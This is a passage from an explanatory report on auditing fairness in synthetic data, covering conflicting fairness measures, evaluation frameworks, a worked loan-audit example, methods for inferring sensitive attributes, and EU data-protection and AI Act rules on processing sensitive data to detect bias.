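The simplest correction divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests. This controls false alarms but makes real harm harder to detect, because it widens the margin for a group of 12 from 0.28 to about 0.47. A reasonable compromise is to choose a few main comparisons in advance, report the others with their margins, and check any worrying result on new people. A non-significant result in a tiny group shouldn't count as evidence that the group is safe.

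### When measures conflict

When outcome rates differ between groups, evaluators have to choose between measures. Suppose that in both groups, a model approves 80% of the people with a favourable label and 20% of the others. The equal opportunity gap and the gap in false positive rates are both zero. But because favourable labels are less common in group B, the model approves 50% of group A and 32% of group B. Of those approved, 80% in group A have a favourable label, compared with 50% in group B.

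A developer could call this model fair by the first two measures and unfair by the others, and more synthetic data would not resolve the conflict. The developer should choose the main measure based on the purpose recorded in the first step. The audit should still report the other measures and the rates for each group, since a gap can close when the better-off group does worse. A gap in accuracy can also be the same size whether the model approves too many people in group B or too few.

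The four-fifths threshold is a poor way to compare groups because it ignores sample size. Suppose a model's real approval rate is 50% in both groups, and the test set has 60 people from group B. If group A's measured rate is exactly 50%, the model will fail the rule about 5% of the time by chance. If its real rate in group B is instead 35%, a ratio of 0.70, it will pass about a quarter of the time. With only 20 people from group B, the model with equal rates would fail 13% of the time.

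The result also depends on which outcome the lender counts. Approval rates of 99% and 90% have a ratio of 0.91, which passes comfortably. But the refusal rates are 1% and 10%, so people in the second group are ten times as likely to be refused.

### What evaluation frameworks leave out

Many frameworks for evaluating synthetic data have no separate category for fairness. *Critical Challenges and Guidelines in Evaluating Synthetic Tabular Data* (2025), a review of 134 publications, sorts evaluation into utility, fidelity and privacy. *Comprehensive evaluation framework for synthetic tabular data in health* uses the same three categories because they are widely accepted. *AI-driven quality enhancement of medical datasets* calls them a triangle, but warns that "fidelity" here means only statistical similarity, which does not show that records are clinically valid or that results will hold at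 another hospital.

The SynEval framework in *Beyond Marginals* (2026) combines six scores into one. They cover how well single columns match the real data, relationships among columns, links between tables, unusual cases, usefulness for prediction and privacy. None of them measures fairness, so a dataset could score well even if its errors were concentrated in one small group. For generated text, *A Survey on Evaluating Quality and Trustworthiness in LLM-Generated Data* compares methods on six dimensions, including diversity and safety, but not fairness between groups.

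The broadest recent review in the life sciences found little agreement even on the basics of evaluating synthetic data. In *An ELIXIR scoping review on domain-specific evaluation metrics for synthetic data*, Fragkouli, Iqbal and colleagues (2026) examined 188 publications for ELIXIR, a European research infrastructure. They found 156 metrics, of which 142 appeared in only one of six fields. Most publications on health records measured fidelity, utility and privacy. The review mentions fairness only in its discussion, as a concern of wider AI guidelines. It excluded preprints and conference papers, where much of the research on fairness appears, so it may understate how often researchers measure fairness.

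In *Standardizing Trust*, a March 2026 interview for the European health-data project SYNTHIA, Fragkouli warned that poorly assessed synthetic data can lead to biased models.

Some frameworks do include fairness. *Towards Fairness in Synthetic Healthcare Data* (Warnecke, Kuhn and colleagues, 2025) scores fairness, utility and resemblance to the source, and applies its framework to TabFairGAN, DECAF, TVAE and CTGAN on a public medical dataset. *SynthTextEval* (2025) includes fairness among the features it uses to compare tools for evaluating private synthetic text.

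Belgodere and colleagues offer the most detailed scheme. They split the real data five times, train each generator afresh on every split, and test classifiers on real people using three measures of the gaps in error rates. They convert the results into indices from 0 to 1 for fidelity, privacy, utility, fairness and robustness, then combine these in a weighted geometric mean:

overall index = exp(Σ weight × log(index))

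Users choose how much weight each index gets in the overall index, and several of the suggested profiles give fairness a weight of zero. On intensive-care records, the synthetic dataset with the highest fairness index, 0.83, also had the lowest utility index, 0.22. Its overall index is 0.43 if fairness and utility count equally and 0.22 if only utility counts.

The indices are also relative, because the method scales each measure against the other synthetic datasets in the comparison. A fairness index of 0.83 means the dataset did better than most of the others, which may all have had large gaps. An auditor therefore also needs the underlying error rates.

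Taking uncertainty into account can change the ranking. On law school admissions data, the researchers first ranked datasets by average score alone, and their own generators did worse than others. Their generators ranked highest once the researchers also penalised scores that varied between splits.

Belgodere and colleagues link their examples to laws, such as New York City's law on automated hiring tools, but leave numerical thresholds to future "policy packs". ISO/IEC TR 24027, a 2021 report on bias in AI systems, is the closest general guidance among technical standards. As a technical report, it describes ways to measure bias but sets no requirements, so a developer cannot use it to certify a synthetic dataset as fair.

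### A completed audit of the loan data

In this example, the lender wants to identify more of group B's qualified applicants by adding 84 synthetic approvals. It will accept the synthetic data if group B's true positive rate rises by at least 0.10 and is higher than with reweighting, group A's rate falls by no more than 0.05, and no column in the new cell has a total variation distance above 0.10. The results from step 5 onwards are invented for illustration.

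| Step | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Purpose, groups and tolerances | Groups A and B, with the limits above recorded before the split | Complete |
| 2. Test data | 240 people from group A and 60 from group B, including 12 approved in group B | Too few to detect a rise of 0.10 |
| 3. Source | Approval rates of 50% (280 of 560) and 20% (28 of 140), a difference of −0.30 ± 0.08 | Clear outcome skew |
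| 4. Composition | 280 approved and 280 refused in group A, 112 and 112 in group B, as planned | Pass |
| 5. Features | Homeowners are 14 of 28 real approved applicants in group B and 71 of 84 synthetic ones, a distance of 0.35 | Fail |
| 6. Labels | Reviewers refuse 2 of 28 real and 6 of 40 synthetic approved applicants, and no repayment data exist for refused applicants | Unresolved |
| 7. Models | Logistic regressions trained on real, reweighted and augmented data with equal tuning | Complete |
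| 8. True positives, group A | Real 108 of 120, reweighted 106, augmented 105 | Within tolerance |
| 8. True positives, group B | Real 6 of 12, reweighted 8, augmented 8 | Inconclusive, and no better than reweighting |
| 8. Equal opportunity gap | Real 0.40 ± 0.29, reweighted 0.22 ± 0.27, augmented 0.21 ± 0.27 | Inconclusive |
| 9. Ten generator runs | The augmented model identifies between 6 and 9 of the 12, with an average of 7.7 | No advantage over reweighting |
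| Decision | Reject this synthetic batch, use reweighting provisionally, and collect more real applicants and repayment data for group B | Repeat the audit with a larger test set |

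## Whether synthetic data can replace sensitive personal data

The audit of the loan data works only if the lender knows which group each applicant belongs to. Many organisations don't hold this information, and some may not lawfully collect it. Supporters of synthetic data often offer it as a way round the problem, but they make four different claims for it.

| Claim | Example | Who still needs real sensitive data |
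|---|---|---|
| It avoids collecting sensitive attributes | The lender never asks about ethnicity and uses synthetic applicants from an outside source | Whoever built and checked the generator |
| It avoids sharing them | The lender gives an auditor a synthetic copy of its records | The lender |
| It supplies missing ones | The lender adds ethnicity to its records using census statistics | The census office |
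| It lets a model work without them | The model makes decisions without seeing ethnicity | The developer, to check what the model uses instead |

Somebody holds real sensitive data in all four cases. What changes is who holds it and for how long.

### Why deleting an attribute leaves its proxies

Deleting the column for a sensitive attribute is the simplest way to make a model work without it, but other columns can be proxies, meaning they carry information about the group. Homeownership is a proxy in the earlier example, where loan officers approved only homeowners. A model trained on their decisions approves group A more often with or without the group column, because more people in group A own homes.

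Van Bekkum's *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems* (2025) gives an example based on a real audit of the Dutch agency that pays student grants. Students who live with their parents get less money, so the agency looks for students who falsely claim to have moved out. In the example, an AI system picks suspects by type of education, age and distance from the parents' home. The system doesn't use ethnicity directly, but the agency can find out whether these criteria act as proxies for it only by comparing them with students' actual ethnicity. Public statistics on ethnicity by postcode would probably not be enough, because they describe everyone in an area, not just students with grants.

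Checking one column at a time can also miss a proxy. Suppose a lender has equal numbers of young city, young rural, older city and older rural applicants. If group B consists of the young city applicants and the older rural ones, it makes up half of each age group and half of each area. Neither age nor area predicts group by itself, but together they predict it perfectly. To find such combinations, the lender has to train a model to predict group from all the inputs, which requires knowing some applicants' real groups.

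A fair generator can weaken the links between proxies and outcomes, and a model trained on its output doesn't need anyone's group as an input when it makes a decision. But the developer still needs the sensitive attribute to decide which links to weaken. In the comparison of ten generators, cutting only the direct link between group and outcome, which is close to deleting the group column, barely narrowed the gap.

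### Auditing with a private synthetic copy

In *Quantitative Auditing of AI Fairness with Differentially Private Synthetic Data*, Yuan and Wang propose a way for auditors to avoid storing sensitive records. A data provider, such as a government agency, sends real records to an independent auditor. The auditor immediately generates a synthetic copy, deletes the originals, and tests models on the copy from then on, so a later breach would expose only synthetic records.

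The generator, like MST, links columns in a tree, keeping the links between the columns that are most informative about each other. Its privacy setting is ε = 1. The researchers took five classifiers that others had tuned on real data and compared six fairness measures on the real records with the averages over 100 synthetic copies.

The average error was below 0.1 for every classifier, but that is a weak test. An auditor who looked at no data at all and reported a gap of zero on every measure would have done nearly as well, as the third column shows. (It is the average of the real gaps.)

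| Data and classifier | Average error, synthetic audit | Average error, reporting zero | Parity gap, real data | Parity gap, synthetic data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, random forest | 0.078 | 0.092 | 0.193 | 0.011 |
| Adult, logistic regression | 0.083 | 0.097 | 0.014 | 0.005 |
| Adult, nearest neighbours | 0.094 | 0.111 | 0.172 | 0.005 |
| COMPAS, random forest | 0.073 | 0.087 | 0.131 | 0.081 |
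| Diabetes, random forest | 0.008 | 0.011 | 0.014 | 0.002 |

For two of the three Adult classifiers, the synthetic audit almost entirely missed a large difference between women and men. With nearest neighbours, the equal opportunity gap also fell, from 0.167 to 0.011. On COMPAS, the synthetic audit overstated the gap in true positive rates, which rose from 0.018 to 0.083.

The most likely cause is that the tree leaves out most of the links between columns. If the copy connects sex to income only through a chain of other columns, each step weakens the connection. The researchers report that results improve when the auditor forces the generator to keep a direct link between the sensitive attribute and the outcome. But the auditor makes the copy before seeing the models, and a model may depend on other columns whose links to sex the copy has lost. The noise added for privacy also causes errors,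 which tend to be larger for small groups.

Even an accurate synthetic copy would support only part of the claim about sharing, because the auditor has the real records at the start. This design shortens the time an outsider holds those records but does not reduce what the agency collects.

### Joining separate datasets

Some organisations have never collected the attribute, so they have nothing to copy. For them, Ramineni, Rahmani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Internal Data*, propose building a test set from two sources that share a column. A bank might know its applicants' savings, occupation and loan outcome, while a census table gives occupation and ethnicity. The program generates a person in three steps:

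1. It draws an occupation.
2. It draws savings and a loan outcome from the bank's records for that occupation.
3. It draws an ethnicity from the census figures for that occupation.

The method assumes that among people with the same occupation, ethnicity is unrelated to savings or loan outcomes. The researchers also tried a version that adds ethnicity to the bank's records and leaves them otherwise unchanged. Another version sorts people into hidden types and treats all columns as independent within each type.

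They tested these on three familiar datasets. They split each dataset by column into two parts that shared a single column, then joined the parts again. Three methods and two choices of shared column gave six joined versions of each dataset. The table shows how far the disparate impact ratio of a decision tree's predictions on the joined data was from its ratio on real data.

| Data and groups compared | Joined data, best to worst | All columns independent | GAN trained on complete data |
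|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, race | 0.063 to 0.144 | 0.390 | 0.003 |
| Adult, sex | 0.002 to 0.162 | 0.669 | 0.048 |
| COMPAS, race | 0.000 to 0.057 | 0.211 | 0.212 |
| COMPAS, sex | 0.016 to 0.079 | 0.138 | 0.351 |
| German Credit, age | 0.170 to 0.218 | 0.195 | 0.199 |
| German Credit, sex | 0.015 to 0.068 | 0.024 | 0.019 |

On Adult and COMPAS, joining was much better than assuming that all columns are independent. On German Credit it was no real improvement, and for age every version was wrong by at least 0.17. The equal opportunity gap is harder to recover. For women and men in Adult, the hidden-type versions missed it by 0.134 and 0.148, about twice the error from assuming independence. A bank without the real figures also can't tell which version is accurate.

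The test was easier than the real task in two ways. Both parts of each dataset described the same population, whereas a bank's applicants differ from the people in a census. And on COMPAS, which gave the best results, the shared column was one of the tool's own risk scores. Censuses don't include those scores, so an auditor would need another dataset that lists them alongside race.

### What joined data cannot reveal

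The result depends mostly on the assumption that group membership and loan approval are independent within an area, which can be badly wrong. Suppose that an area has 100 loan applicants, 30 in group B and the rest in group A, and that the lender approves 50 of them. Those 50 could include all of group B or none of it, so group B's approval rate could be anything from 0% to 100%, and group A's would be anything from 71% down to 29%. Assuming independence gives both groups a rate of 50% and hides any gap.

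Using more areas doesn't necessarily help. Here is one way the loan table's applicants might be spread over two areas:

| Area | Group A | Group B | Approved | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 350 | 150 | 250 | 50% |
| South | 450 | 50 | 190 | 38% |

Most of group B lives in the north, where approval is more common. The joined data would therefore show an approval rate of 47% for group B and about 43% for group A. The lender would conclude that it slightly favours group B, when the true rates are 20% for group B and 50% for group A.

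In general, if b is group B's share of an area's applicants and a is the overall approval rate there, group B's rate must lie between

max(0, (a + b − 1)/b) and min(1, a/b)

The range is narrow when almost everyone in the area belongs to one group. If group B makes up 95% of applicants and the lender approves half of all applicants, group B's approval rate is between 47% and 53%. But then the postcode practically reveals each person's group. A shared column that predicts ethnicity well enough to make joining accurate also lets the lender infer it, which weakens the privacy argument for this method.

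A follow-up paper by Ramineni, Rahmani and colleagues (2025), also titled *Beyond Internal Data*, drops the assumption and reports the whole range. For a model that uses savings and occupation, the approval rate of a group is

P(approved | group) = Σ P(approved | savings, occupation) × P(savings, occupation | group)

where the sum covers every combination of savings and occupation. The bank knows the first factor, because it is the bank's own model. The second is missing. If savings, occupation and group each have two values, there are eight unknown probabilities, and the two tables supply enough constraints to fix all but two of them. The program tries 100 values for each of those two, discards impossible combinations, and calculates the fairness measure for every one that remains.

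The range contained the true value in all 25,000 simulations, but it was wide, averaging 0.569 for the difference in approval rates. A range that wide, centred on the loan table's gap, would run from about −0.58 to −0.02, so the lender could only just rule out equal treatment.

The researchers also suggest using the middle of the range as an estimate, because its error averaged only −0.002 over 25,000 simulations. This average is misleading because they drew the simulated populations at random, so errors in opposite directions cancelled out. The errors had a standard deviation of 0.151, so a single lender's estimate could be off by far more than 0.002.

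A range of possible values can still be enough to answer some questions. In a simplified version of the Adult dataset with three yes-or-no columns, every possible disparate impact ratio was below 0.8, so an auditor could say that the model fails the four-fifths rule without knowing anyone's sex. The method has so far handled only three such columns, and the number of combinations doubles with each one added.

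### When EU law allows the real data

Under European law, whether synthetic data is adequate is a legal question. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) generally bans organisations from processing "special categories" of personal data, including data on ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation. Age and sex are not special categories, so a lender comparing women with men needs no special exemption, though ordinary data protection rules apply. People can consent to the use of special category data, but van Bekkum notes that consent is often invalid because the organisation has too much power over the person.

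Article 10(5) of the AI Act of 2024 created an exemption that let providers of high-risk AI systems process special categories of data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. A provider is an organisation that develops a system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. High-risk systems include many used in hiring, education, policing and credit scoring.

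The exemption covered only developers of high-risk systems. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights told a Dutch dating app that it could and should change its algorithm to prevent discrimination. But van Bekkum points out that the app's developer could not use the exemption, because dating apps are not on the high-risk list. Deployers, the organisations that use a system, could not use the exemption either, although bias may appear only after deployment.

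The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) deleted Article 10(5) and moved the exemption to a new Article 4a. The new article keeps the exemption for providers of high-risk systems and extends it to deployers of those systems and to providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. These added groups may use it only for biases likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. The article doesn't require them to look for bias.

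The conditions are the same for everyone, and all six must hold:

| Condition in Article 4a | What it could mean for the lender |
|---|---|
| Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, cannot do the job effectively | It has to show why a synthetic copy or joined data would not be good enough |
| Technical limits on reuse, and state-of-the-art security, including pseudonymisation | It replaces names with codes and blocks other uses, such as marketing |
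| Strict, documented control of access | Only authorised staff bound by confidentiality can open the file |
| No transfer to other parties or access by them | It keeps the file in-house |
| Deletion once the bias is corrected or the retention period ends, whichever comes first | It cannot keep the file for unrelated future projects |
| Written reasons why the processing was strictly necessary and other data would not do | It records the alternatives it considered |

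The regulation came into force on 27 July 2026. It also postponed the main duties for high-risk systems, including the duty to examine datasets for bias. Those duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed areas such as employment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. According to the preamble, providers should be able to start work on bias before they have to comply.

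The EU's data protection authorities issued a joint opinion on the proposal on 20 January 2026. According to the National Law Review, they recommended that such processing still be allowed only when strictly necessary, with a clearly limited scope and robust safeguards. The final text applies the strict necessity requirement to every group it covers.

An organisation that meets all six conditions still needs an ordinary legal basis under the GDPR. Van Bekkum, writing about the earlier article, thought the most plausible basis was the provider's legal obligation to check for bias. That reasoning is harder to apply to the organisations added in 2026, because the new article gives them no such obligation. They may have to rely on legitimate interest instead, which gives people the right to object. If many people in one group object, the remaining data may no longer represent that group.

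### How much synthetic data must be able to do

The first condition depends on what counts as "effectively", and the article sets no threshold. A synthetic audit that gives a parity gap of 0.011 when the real gap is 0.193 is plainly not effective. An error of 0.03 is harder to judge, because it would hardly matter if the real gap were 0.30 but could hide a gap of 0.04.

Van Bekkum interprets "strictly necessary" in light of rulings in which the EU's Court of Justice considered whether a less intrusive measure would still achieve the aim. On this reading, a provider has to say which biases it is looking for, how finding them would help prevent discrimination, and why it needs each piece of data. It should prefer methods that use less sensitive data, and use a sample in preference to the full dataset. This standard is hard to meet in work on bias because the AI Act doesn't define bias or explain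 how a statistical gap relates to discrimination in law.

Read literally, the ban on transfers would also prevent a lender that relies on Article 4a from sending real records to an outside auditor, which is the first step of the procedure Yuan and Wang propose. The lender would have to make the synthetic copy itself, and the auditor would have to trust that copy. The same problem arises between a bank and the company that supplies its scoring model. Both are now allowed to process sensitive data to look for bias, but not to pass it to each other.

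A synthetic copy could get round that restriction if the law treats it as anonymous. The AI Act mentions synthetic and anonymised data together, as if they had the same status, which van Bekkum calls a slip of the pen. Under the GDPR, the status of synthetic data depends on whether anyone could link the records to a real person. If a generator copied the records of the 28 approved applicants from group B in the training data, its output would fail that test.

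### The circularity objection

The law requires providers to consider synthetic data before they use real sensitive data. But a generator can reproduce the link between ethnicity and loan approval only if it has learned that link from existing data. Van Bekkum therefore observes that a provider may need the exemption for using sensitive data to make the synthetic data. The provider then needs real attributes again to check that the synthetic data is accurate.

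Testing a model for bias may require sensitive data from only a small share of applicants. To measure group B's true positive rate to within 0.10, the lender needed about 480 people from that group, or about 2,400 applicants if group B is a fifth of the total. A lender with 100,000 applicants could avoid collecting sensitive data from the other 97,600.

This reply is a sound argument for sampling but a weak one for synthetic data. Once the lender has a real sample of 2,400 people, it can measure the gap directly. Generating 100,000 synthetic applicants from that sample would add no information about the lender's decisions and might introduce errors. The synthetic version is useful when someone else needs the data, or when the lender wants to delete the sample but still run rough tests later.

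The objection is also weaker if another organisation has already collected the data lawfully. Van Bekkum suggests that a trusted third party or a national statistics office could supply it. The lender then collects none of it itself, but has to show that the outside data fit its own applicants. The same difficulty arose with the Dutch student grants, where figures for a whole area gave little information about the students in it.

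### Diversity-washing and consent

Other critics worry about how organisations will use the claim that they no longer need real people's data. One of the two risks Whitney and Norman (2024) describe in *Real Risks of Fake Data* is "diversity-washing", in which a developer adds synthetic people to make a dataset look more diverse and becomes falsely confident that the system works for everyone. They base this on a real case in which synthetic faces were used to evaluate face recognition.

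The risk is greatest when a dataset's labels are the only evidence of its diversity. A set of 10,000 synthetic faces divided equally between four ethnic groups looks balanced, even if the generator learned one group from a few hundred photographs. Synthetic medical images have already had this problem, often failing to match the requested age or skin tone. Developers can reduce the risk by reporting how many real people in each group the generator learned from and by testing the finished system on real people.

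Their other concern is consent. A company might train a generator on people's photographs without permission, then train its face recognition model only on the generated faces. It could truthfully say that the recognition model was never trained on photographs of real people. Whitney and Norman discuss what this means for the US Federal Trade Commission, which treats consent as central when deciding how companies may collect data and what happens to models built on it. In 2021, for example, the commission required the photo app company Everalbum to delete models it had developed from its users' photos. Such an order is harder to apply if the final model was trained on a generator's synthetic data instead of directly on the photos.

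The problem comes from how the company obtained the photographs. If the people in them had agreed to let the company train a generator on their images, using its output would not evade their consent. But they would have to know what the generator was for. Someone who agrees to medical research, for example, may not expect an insurer to train a model on synthetic patients based on their records.

Helm, Lipp and Pujadas (2024) make a broader criticism in *Generating reality and silencing debate*. They treat synthetic data as a "discursive device" and argue that promising a technical fix for AI's privacy and bias problems can shut down arguments that are really political. In the loan example, the lender's customers might object to automated decisions altogether, or want a say in which groups count. The lender may never ask them if it announces that synthetic applicants have solved the problem.

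This criticism matters most for the claim about avoiding collection. When an organisation asks people for sensitive information, they can refuse, describe themselves in their own terms, or ask why it wants the information. They can't do this when the organisation generates the answers. However, one could make the same criticism of most technical remedies for bias, and it doesn't show that any particular synthetic dataset is inaccurate.

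### The strongest case for substitution

The best argument for synthetic data is that an imperfect audit using it is often the only audit possible. Many organisations have no data on ethnicity or disability and will not get any soon. Ramineni and colleagues point out that outside auditors may receive no records, only access to a model's decisions.

Whether an imperfect audit is better than none depends on how it fails. A single figure close to zero, when the true gap is large, could stop people from investigating further. A range from no gap to a severe one would not falsely reassure anyone, and could help justify collecting real data. It might even serve as the evidence required under Article 4a, since it shows that other data cannot establish the size of the gap.

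The case is even stronger if one trusted body collects the data. A statistics office could hold real records of income, housing, ethnicity and disability, generate a privacy-preserving synthetic version, and measure its errors for each group before publishing it. Hundreds of developers could then test models on the synthetic version without building hundreds of sensitive databases that hackers might steal. This also answers much of the circularity objection, because the office checking the synthetic data lawfully holds the real records.

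Some evidence suggests that such a copy could be accurate enough. In tests by Pereira and colleagues, AIM's private copy of Adult led to almost the same parity gap as the real data, but MST's copy led to a gap less than half as large. The office would therefore have to choose its generator carefully and publish the error for each use it tested.

A lender could use this kind of dataset to find out whether a model tends to treat homeownership or postcode as a stand-in for ethnicity, but the dataset would not show whether the lender's own loan officers had refused creditworthy people in group B, because the census does not include those decisions.
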